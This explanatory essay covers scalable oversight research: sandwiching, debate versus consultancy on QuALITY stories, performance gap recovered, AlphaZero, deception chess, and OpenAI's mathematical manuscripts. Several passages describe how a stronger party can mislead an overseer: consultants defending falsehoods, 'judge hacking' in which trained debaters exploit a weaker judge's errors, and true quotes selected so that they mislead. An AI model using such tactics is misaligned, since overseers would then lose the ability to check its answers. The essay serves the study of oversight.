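# Artificial capability gaps in oversight experiments and how well they stand in for superhuman AI

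## Why oversight experiments handicap the overseer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where it is more capable than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the aim as supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach and pass roughly human performance.

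The problem arises from how developers train current language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no human reader could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Raters who cannot distinguish a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both. As *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out, training then produces models that sound truthful without necessarily being so.

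In some fields a program can check a model's work, for instance by running tests on code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that models now rival the best humans in such fields but lag in fuzzier ones, like creative writing or designing scientific experiments. In the fuzzier fields, developers still rely on expert labels, which are expensive, or on ratings from other language models, which are noisy and which a model in training can learn to exploit.

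Researchers have proposed oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for helping an overseer (many papers say "judge") evaluate a more capable system. The help often comes from other AI models that criticise the system's answer or argue against it. To score a protocol, a researcher has to compare the overseer's verdicts with the right answers. If the system is superhuman and nobody can check its answers, the researcher can't tell an overseer who judged well from one the system fooled. If the system is weaker than the overseer, the right answers are easy to get, but the overseer doesn't need the protocol. A useful experiment therefore needs an experimenter who knows the answer and an overseer who does not, which researchers arrange by handicapping the overseer.

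### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental paradigm the following year. They call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts understand the task and try honestly to do it well, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires, so they cannot do it reliably or check the model's attempts. The model has most of the knowledge and skill the task requires, but does not reliably give good answers when simply asked. The experts have everything they need to judge the result.

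Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a good deal of outdated work, debunked work and amateur opinion from social media. People with no medical training must try to get it to give only sound advice. They may question the model however they like, for example by asking the same question in many forms and keeping only the answers that stay consistent. They may not consult clinicians, the medical literature or any other source of expertise until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then examine what the model does.

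Participants are barred from consulting experts during the experiment because people overseeing a superhuman system will have no expert to turn to. If clinicians corrected the participants along the way, the experiment would partly measure the clinicians' skill. Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which the non-experts try things until they are satisfied, and an outer loop, in which the experts grade the result and the researchers revise the protocol and start again. The eventual goal is a protocol reliable enough that the inner loop gives the right result on the first attempt, since there will be no outer loop with a superhuman system.

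Few experiments implement all of this. Bowman and colleagues dropped the experts and used multiple-choice questions from existing datasets, so they could grade answers against a key. This is much easier, but it limits the test to questions with one agreed answer. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, and acknowledged that this removes one of the hard parts of real oversight, deciding without feedback whether a method is good enough to rely on. In their experiments, people with an unreliable chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. Many later researchers also replace the non-expert human with a weaker AI model.

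### The QuALITY questions

A large share of these experiments take their questions and correct answers from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models could understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English texts that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain writing, and most of those stories are science fiction.

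Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote the questions. Three or five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered them. Pang and colleagues took the majority answer, counting the writer's own, as correct, and removed any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. For each question, another five people had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The questions that most of these hurried readers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the total. New readers with unlimited time, answering by majority vote in groups of three, still matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions and 93.5% of all questions.

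This setup is useful for oversight research because an "expert" is just someone who has read the story. Any fluent reader can become one in perhaps half an hour, and an experimenter can create a non-expert by withholding the story. Because the stories are fiction, overseers can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge. Michael and colleagues asked their overseers for a probability before any argument began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%.

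### Three procedures for one question

One of the questions asks what a character named Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever. This question is short, but it comes from the easy half of the dataset, and oversight experiments tend to use harder ones. Experimenters usually keep only the right answer and one wrong one, so an overseer who has not read the story might have to choose between "being lost and alone" and "losing his mind".

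In direct question answering, the overseer picks an answer without help, which gives a baseline. Nothing in the question's wording favours either fear, so over many such questions the overseer will be right about half the time. Researchers often run the test again with the story in front of the overseer to estimate the best score any protocol could reach.

In consultancy, a single consultant who has read the story argues for one of the two answers. Michael and colleagues assigned this answer at random, so the consultant argued for the wrong one half the time. The overseer can ask questions, and the consultant can reply with short passages from the story, called verified quotes because software confirms that they occur in the text. The overseer can trust the wording of these quotes, but not necessarily the consultant's selection or interpretation of them. A consultant assigned to defend "losing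 his mind" may build a fluent argument from genuine quotes, with nobody present to mention what they leave out.

Debate adds that other person. Two debaters who have both read the story defend opposite answers, and the overseer decides between them. The idea goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, and it rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Michael and colleagues ran it as follows:

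1. The overseer reads the question and states a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement, neither seeing the other's. A statement may run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verified quotes.
3. The overseer responds, perhaps with a question or a demand for evidence, and updates the probabilities.
4. The overseer either ends the debate or pays a small penalty in points for another round, in which the debaters reply in turn.

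The penalty for longer debates keeps the overseer less informed than the debaters. Each round can reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, so if debates could go on indefinitely, the debaters could quote the whole text and the overseer would know as much as they do.

Experimenters make consultants defend falsehoods to supply the dishonesty that the experiment is meant to test against. Current models are mostly truthful, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes, so a weak overseer who accepted every answer from a strong model would score very well while exercising no oversight. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the trained system misleads its rater whenever that is rewarded.

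Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat. According to the benchmark paper, a win for debate over this kind of consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That seems largely right, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They also test "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks correct, to measure how much a protocol would amplify mistakes the model already makes. Elasky and colleagues use an open version as their main comparison. A report that debate "beat consultancy" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of consultancy was used and whether debate also beat direct question answering.

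### Four kinds of gap

Hiding the story is only one way to put an overseer at a disadvantage, and the Russell question can illustrate the others. In an information gap, the model has read something the overseer isn't allowed to see, such as the story. In a time gap, the overseer gets too little time to do the task properly. Bowman and colleagues, for example, let their participants open the story but gave them five minutes with it. In a tool gap, the model is allowed to use search, code or a calculator and the overseer isn't, as when only the model can run a text search for Russell's name. In an expertise gap, the overseer lacks the knowledge or skill the task needs, even with the same materials, like someone who has the whole story but reads English poorly.

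Experimenters can create an expertise gap by giving professional exam questions to laypeople. More commonly, they use a weaker language model as the overseer and have stronger models argue, which is fast and needs no recruitment. A single experiment can contain several gaps. For example, a small model judging a debate about a story it cannot read has both less information and less ability than the debaters.

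### Scoring a protocol

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across experiments, because the overseers start from different places. Many researchers therefore report the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the overseer's unaided score and the ceiling that a protocol closes:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{protocol score} - \text{unaided score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{unaided score}}$$

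Suppose an overseer gets 50% of questions right without help and 90% with the story open, which is the ceiling, and debate raises the score from 50% to 74%. Debate has then recovered (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.6 of the gap. A value of 0 means the protocol did not help, and 1 means it brought the overseer to the ceiling. The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. If an overseer already scores 86% against a ceiling of 90%, two more correct answers on a hundred questions are enough to recover half the gap.

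The ceiling also differs between experiments. Burns and colleagues, who defined the measure, trained a strong model on a weak model's labels. They used the weak model's own performance as the unaided score and the strong model's performance after training on correct labels as the ceiling. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied the same formula to questions about a story hidden from the overseer, used the score of an overseer who could read the story as the ceiling, and reported 60% for debate.

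Researchers still use the training version of these experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising training methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. AI agents then raised that figure to 0.97 in five more days. This is close to the maximum, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the two models resembles the one between a person and a superhuman system.

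An experiment has an upward bias if it makes a protocol look better than it would be with superhuman AI, and a downward bias if it makes the protocol look worse. Hidden-story experiments may well have an upward bias, because a debater can often settle the question by quoting the right sentence, and a superhuman system may not be able to convey its reasons through quotations. They may also have a downward bias. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current models judge debates poorly because their training favours answering questions directly, and that they would improve with practice. If so, debate has been scoring lower than it would with a trained overseer. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the score.

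The choice of handicap can change whether a protocol appears to help. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the overseer, debate beat direct question answering for all but the weakest overseer. When the overseer saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model, debate helped a little or not at all. Anyone planning or relying on such an experiment has to decide which handicap is most informative about overseeing a system whose answers nobody can check.

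## What an artificial gap has to reproduce

A researcher can judge a handicap only against some description of the gap it stands in for. Nobody has yet supervised a system that exceeds people at everything, so any such description is partly guesswork. Still, the arguments about superhuman AI, and a few fields where machines already outperform people, suggest five questions to ask of an artificial gap:

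1. Breadth: does the gap span many abilities at once?
2. Persistence: does it remain when the overseer gets more time, documents and tools?
3. Incomprehension: are some steps beyond the overseer's understanding even when the model displays all of them?
4. Exploitation: can the model take advantage of the overseer's systematic errors?
5. No expert: is there nobody who already has the answer?

### The reasons behind the five questions

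Kenton and colleagues raised the question of breadth in 2024 as an objection to experiments built on hidden stories. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they conclude that an experimental gap should ideally come from several abilities too. An overseer with a single weakness can rely on their other abilities. Someone who hasn't read the story about Russell still reads English as well as the debaters do, knows roughly how frightened people behave, and notices when two quotes contradict each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to create a broader gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and chose judge models that score below it across standard benchmarks. They admit that this is a limited measure,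 but it covers skills such as persuasion, in which a hidden text leaves debaters and judges equal.

It is easy to test whether a gap persists. The experimenter gives the overseer the documents, the tools and plenty of time, and checks whether unaided accuracy rises to the model's level. If the gap comes from hiding a story from the overseer, accuracy reaches that level after half an hour of reading. An experiment with that kind of gap tests oversight under limited resources, which is still useful to anyone who thinks limited resources are the main problem in oversight.

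Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws a related distinction between bounded and radical capability asymmetry. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them, but this asymmetry is bounded because the legislators have staff economists, can see whether inflation met its target, and can replace the bank's leaders. Asymmetry becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the other party's performance for themselves. Rost argues that a system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all of these safeguards together, because each one relies on the overseers' own ability to judge. When a central bank is secretive about its reasoning, by contrast, legislators can still question and replace its leaders.

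This argument is theoretical, with no measurements to support it, but it gives a reason to distrust oversight protocols with several layers. Cross-examination and a second judge may look like separate safeguards when the gap is bounded, but both may depend on somebody understanding the arguments.

Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which overseers lack access to, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they can't follow even with full access. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque because its developer kept its workings as a trade secret. Hiding a story from the overseer creates only opacity. Rost expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, arguing that a system whose advantage comes from operations people cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in human terms. That doesn't quite follow, since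 many ideas are very hard to find but fairly easy to follow once found. How much superhuman reasoning will be of this kind is probably the most important unknown in the subject, because debate and similar protocols work by explaining things to the overseer.

Exploitation is called judge hacking in this literature: a model learns what the overseer reliably gets wrong and uses it to win. Carro and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that no supersonic aircraft ever existed. That person will also tend to accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s merely encouraged exploratory research, when it in fact constrained an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half of their judges to start from a mistaken belief of this sort. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging, but the debaters did not know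 what the judges believed and had not been trained to persuade them, so they were not searching for errors to exploit. Carro and colleagues report that when other researchers did train debaters on a weaker model's verdicts, the debaters learned to hack the judge.

This matters for most of the existing evidence, which comes from models that experimenters only instruct to argue. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only after training is complete. Their own experiments involve no training, and neither do Carro and colleagues'.

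The absence of an expert is the one property that an experimenter can never fully reproduce, because scoring requires an answer. Settled questions may also be easier to argue about honestly than unsettled ones. One workaround is to use questions whose answers become known later.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the five properties apply to them unevenly. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. An overseer falls behind it only because there is never enough time to retrace every step, so a time gap reproduces this form rather well.

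A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation over a wide range of fields. Its main feature is breadth, so specialists could follow each piece of its work, but no single overseer could follow all of it. An information gap resembles this to some degree.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could not learn calculus even with more time and a better library. Only this form is sure to have persistence in the strict sense, and only this form has incomprehension, which makes it the hardest to imitate by taking something away from a competent adult.

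Exploitation and the lack of an expert can occur with any of the three. A system that is only faster than humans could try thousands of phrasings on a simulated overseer in the time a real one takes to read a page. It could also reach an answer years before any human specialist.

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

Chess offers a real but narrow gap of the quality kind. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn from it. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that correspond to a plan over several moves. They kept the patterns that carry information absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

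Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, near the top of the human scale. Each solved a set of positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

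All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Each saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, and the percentages work out to 13 right answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster got only one more position right. No comparison group solved the second set without the lesson, and the researchers acknowledge that the positions may have varied in difficulty. They had also discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn, which presumably removed some that people couldn't learn either.

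The players' comments may be more informative than the scores. In one position AlphaZero placed a bishop where it provoked a pawn advance, because the advanced pawn would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had missed this idea, but after seeing the calculations called the move "clever" and explained why it was good. The idea was hard to find but easy enough to follow. The lesson on another concept, which involved valuing space over captured pieces, did not work. A player found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson, then rejected the corresponding move in a later position.

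Judged by the five questions, this gap has little breadth, and nobody was trying to mislead anyone. But no human expert could mark the answers, so Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. A grandmaster who found a better move would have been marked wrong. The study therefore measures whether people can come to agree with a stronger system, but an overseer also has to notice when the system is wrong.

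### Deception chess

Some volunteers on an online forum tried a version in which the stronger party may be lying. In deception chess, a weak player plays a stronger opponent and takes advice from three much better players. One adviser is honest and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The weak player has to work out during the game whose advice to follow.

The player won the first game, with advisers who were better by perhaps 700 rating points, roughly the gap between a casual player and a strong club player. The win is weaker evidence for oversight than it looks. The player finished the game thinking it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had recommended good moves for the first half of the game to earn trust. At one point the honest adviser urged a bad queen move and a liar talked the player out of it, which a more capable liar would not have done.

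The second game had a complete beginner as the player and ended in checkmate. The honest adviser had insisted that one capture was a horrible blunder, but the clock was running down and the player captured anyway. The advisers couldn't discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they fell back on general strategic principles, which a dishonest adviser can cite as easily as an honest one. This is weak evidence that honest advice loses its advantage as the gap widens, because it comes from only two games, with different players and opponents.

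The beginner also misread the chess notation several times, and forum members disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. One argued that the mistakes belonged in the experiment, since people who oversee advanced AI will also make basic errors, and part of an honest adviser's job is to prevent them. Another replied that a player who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if all three advisers were honest. A third game with only honest advisers would have settled the disagreement by showing how much of the loss came from the lies. Some more formal experiments also lack this control.

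Deception chess reproduces exploitation, including of time pressure, which the AlphaZero study does not. It doesn't reproduce incomprehension, because the advisers were club players who could explain everything they knew. During the discussion, somebody proposed giving the advisers chess engines, and another participant objected that they would then be recommending moves without understanding the reasons for them. That is an argument for allowing engines if the aim is to imitate a superhuman adviser.

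### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts claim to settle questions that specialists had left open for years, so there was no answer key for them. This is probably the widest gap between a model and its overseers that anyone has been able to examine in public.

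The gap hardly matters for the part of the collection written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem and justifies every step in a form that a program can check. An author who omits a step has to leave a placeholder, which anyone can search for. An overseer can then accept the theorem without following the argument. The overseer must still trust the checking program and read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure they express the intended theorem, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. A short certificate in a debate plays a similar role, though with Lean a computer does the checking and the length of the proof is no obstacle.

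Checking can also be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. The ten earlier results that the company announced in August 2026 all had complete Lean proofs and, according to Quartz, no placeholders. Rost's argument that all safeguards weaken together does not hold here, because whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how much the overseer understands.

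The remaining weak point is that people may misread what a formal proof shows. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Nobody had to give up the theorem, but anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean code was relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

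Most of the October manuscripts are in a worse position. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation by late November. For the rest, readers must judge the argument itself. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised fourteen more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those seventeen are a little over 2% of the collection, but the true error rate could be much higher because this counts only the problems found early.

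Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove right or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Specialists need to be able to read the manuscripts to find those errors, and Infobae describes the writing as very uneven. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He had the full text, expert training and no deadline, and still couldn't reach a verdict. Poor writing may explain that better than superhuman reasoning does, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

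On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous open problem. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The physicists say they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

The manuscripts without a Lean proof could test oversight protocols better than most artificial gaps do. Mathematicians could judge a disputed proof with the help of a debate between models, record their verdicts, and score them once a formal proof appears. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans to add formalisations as they become available. A Lean proof confirms that a theorem is true, but the lack of one could mean that the manuscript is wrong or only that nobody has finished formalising it.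 The experiment would therefore quickly show how often overseers reject sound proofs, but would take much longer to show how often they accept bad ones, the error that matters more for safety.

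## Hiding the source text from the overseer

In many debate experiments, the overseer could easily understand the source text but is not allowed to read it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) recommended this because existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so no debaters could out-think a human judge. It proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better.

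Hiding the source text makes the experiments possible, but it creates a gap that is unusually easy to close, because anyone who has read the story can quote the sentence that settles the question.

### Judging a debate about an unread story

Khan and colleagues used this design with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a QuALITY story and defend opposite answers to a question about it. The overseer, a person or another model, sees the question and the answers but not the story. In each of three rounds, each debater writes up to 150 words without seeing the other's argument for that round, so the overseer reads at most 900 words of debate before choosing an answer.

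Each debater marks the passages it quotes from the story. A program converts the passage and the story to lower case, strips out the punctuation and looks for an exact match. It labels the quote verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues adopted this system and told their model judges to treat words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified too. But Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes even after being told not to.

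A verified quote can still mislead. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed he was afraid of dying", a debater can quote "he was afraid of dying" and the program will confirm it. The program doesn't check whether the speaker is the narrator or a lying character. It also ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn a question into a statement and the program would still confirm it. Michael and colleagues restored a little of the context by showing their judges the quotes in the order they appear in the story.

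### Short certificates

Suppose a 5,000-word story follows a spaceship that never returns, and the question is whether anybody warned the captain before the launch. If somebody did, the story might contain this line: "Captain, if you launch tonight the fuel line will freeze, and not one of us is going to come back." That line is 20 words, or 0.4% of the text, and it is all an overseer needs to read. It is a short certificate, meaning a small piece of evidence that settles a question and that the overseer can check alone.

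If nobody warned the captain, no short quotation can prove it, because the warning could be somewhere else in the story. An adviser could prove it only by showing the overseer all 5,000 words. But if the claim is false, an opponent who has read the story can refute it by quoting the 20 words that contain the warning. A single adviser who has to argue that there was no warning has no reason to mention them.

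| | The story contains a warning | The story contains no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues that there was one | Quotes it | Has nothing to quote |
| Consultant argues that there was none | Leaves it out | Has nothing to leave out |
| Debate | One debater quotes it | Neither debater can quote it |

When a consultant argues that there was a warning, the overseer can ask to see it. But when the consultant argues that there was none, the overseer can't tell whether that is true and has to guess. If the four combinations of warning or no warning and honest or dishonest consultant are equally common, the overseer is right 75% of the time. In a debate between competent debaters, the overseer is always right, because a debater who could quote the warning would do so. Michael and colleagues measured 74% accuracy for human consultancy, but the match is probably luck, since their questions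 were more varied and people also made other mistakes.

Human judges who chose wrongly were often guessing without the key evidence. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose wrongly and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their failed consultancies.

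An overseer can judge some questions without hearing from an opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate (2025)* formally defines questions for which both "yes" and "no" have a proof short enough to check within a set time. Whether a letter came from the captain's brother or his sister is probably one of these questions, if the story names the sender. The overseer can ask a lone consultant for the line that names the sender and reject the answer if the consultant can't provide it. An opponent becomes useful when a claim is about something missing from the text, or when one quote looks convincing until someone produces another.

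An opponent's silence is evidence only if the opponent has searched the text well. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly. Often it never used a passage in the story that would have settled the question. As a fallback for such cases, Michael and colleagues suggest deciding a debate only when one side has positively proved its point. This is safer, but the judge can no longer draw the inference from silence that made debate better than a single adviser in the captain's story.

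### How much of a debate an overseer must inspect

Some questions about a text have no decisive quote on either side, but an opposing debater can still make them easy to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge can read, from the source and the debaters' messages combined, and still let the honest debater win against any opponent.

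Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that the captain's name appears exactly 31 times in the 5,000 words. The answer depends on every word, so no quote can prove it. Instead, Alice must write down the running total after each word. If the true count is not 31, at least one step is wrong, and her opponent Bob names the position of a wrong step, which takes only 13 bits. The judge looks at the word in that position and the totals just before and after it, and rules for Bob if the word doesn't account for the change in the total.

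The same method works for any computation that the debaters can break into simple logical steps. For a computation of $s$ steps, the number of bits that the judge has to read is at most

$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

A computation of a million steps needs 23 bits, and one of a trillion steps needs 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that any problem that debate can settle efficiently requires a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the source's length. They give the example of a source of a million bits and a judge who makes about 20 queries.

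The length of the text in a hidden-text experiment is a poor measure of the size of the capability gap. In principle, if the story in the example were ten times as long, Alice and Bob would have far more work to do, but the judge would have to read only three or four more bits.

The theory also explains why the overseer needs some contact with the source. If two stories differ only in one sentence, which decides the answer, a liar debating the first story can write exactly what an honest debater would write about the second. The two debates then produce the same transcript, so a judge who never sees the crucial sentence must give the same verdict on both stories and be wrong about one. Randomly choosing where to look doesn't remove the problem. Khan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own experiment, noting that without verified quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could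 invent another story.

Real experiments fall short of the theory in several ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judge read any part of the source directly, whereas a hidden-text overseer sees only what the debaters choose to quote. The theory also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between actual language models need so few queries. Their judge checks a mechanical step, but deciding whether a sentence expresses fear takes human judgement, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate (2026)* aims to design protocols that consult a human as rarely as possible. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, far more than 23 bits.

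### Revealing a few pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six bright pixels picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. They could not lie about a pixel, but each could choose the ones that helped their case.

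| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% came from letting the honest debater choose pixels against one wrong digit at a time, not from reducing ten options to two. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if it won any of those games, so the honest debater still had to beat all nine lies. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit wins if the judge settles on any wrong one, and there may be no single set of pixels that rules them all out. This is why experiments with stories also fix both answers before the argument begins.

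Most of the successful lies were of one type. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, and every stroke of a 5, for example, fits inside an 8. The honest debater needed to show a dark spot where an 8 would have a line, which the rules didn't allow. As in the captain's story, the honest side had to prove that something was missing and had no way to point to it.

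The pixel experiment has an advantage over nearly all the text experiments because its liar actively looked for the judge's mistakes. Before each move, the debaters searched 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to evaluate them. Debate still helped a lot. But the judge only had to tell ten digits apart and never had to follow an argument, so the result is weak evidence about debates in words.

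Irving and colleagues also designed a game in which two people debate in words whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. For example, Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until Bob can't explain away a particular spot, and Alice reveals it. The one-pixel limit hardly matters, because Bob can expose Alice if she lies about a colour, so if he doesn't, he is in effect agreeing with her. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult, but they played the game only informally and give no figures.

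### Results with hidden stories

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in 2023. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. They hired 30 human judges, kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best, and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions in the final test.

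| Overseer and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Overseer reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans judging humans, 2023 | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Humans judging GPT-4, 2023 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Humans judging GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model judging GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

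The 50% figures are the odds judges gave before any argument began. The 60% comes from a different set of 24 questions, so the improvement from 60% to 88% is approximate. The 89% comes from the original QuALITY readers, and Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they kept only questions on which those readers all agreed.

With debate, judges did nearly as well as people who read the story, while seeing little of it. Judges of human debates saw 3.5% of the story on average, and judges of human consultancies saw 5.8%. Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus a penalty for extra rounds. A judge who gave even odds and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than that, while judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than if they had not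 consulted anyone.

In the 2023 experiments with GPT-4, however, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Debate adds little when judges can already tell that a consultant is being dishonest, and GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

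Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging for debate, since training on a judge's verdicts would also push models to be more persuasive. But choosing among 16 drafts applies much less of this pressure than full training would. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* reports that judges also became more accurate when debaters were trained against copies of themselves, again on stories the judge could not read.

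### When the overseer can open the story

Before Michael and colleagues' study, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY questions in two experiments in 2022. Their judges could open the story for only 90 seconds. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, while the earlier ones stopped after one or two turns. Their judges could question the debaters. Their judges also could not read the story at all, so they had to pay attention to the argument. A judge with 90 seconds to read the story may learn more by skimming it than from the debaters' snippets, and may then ignore the debaters.

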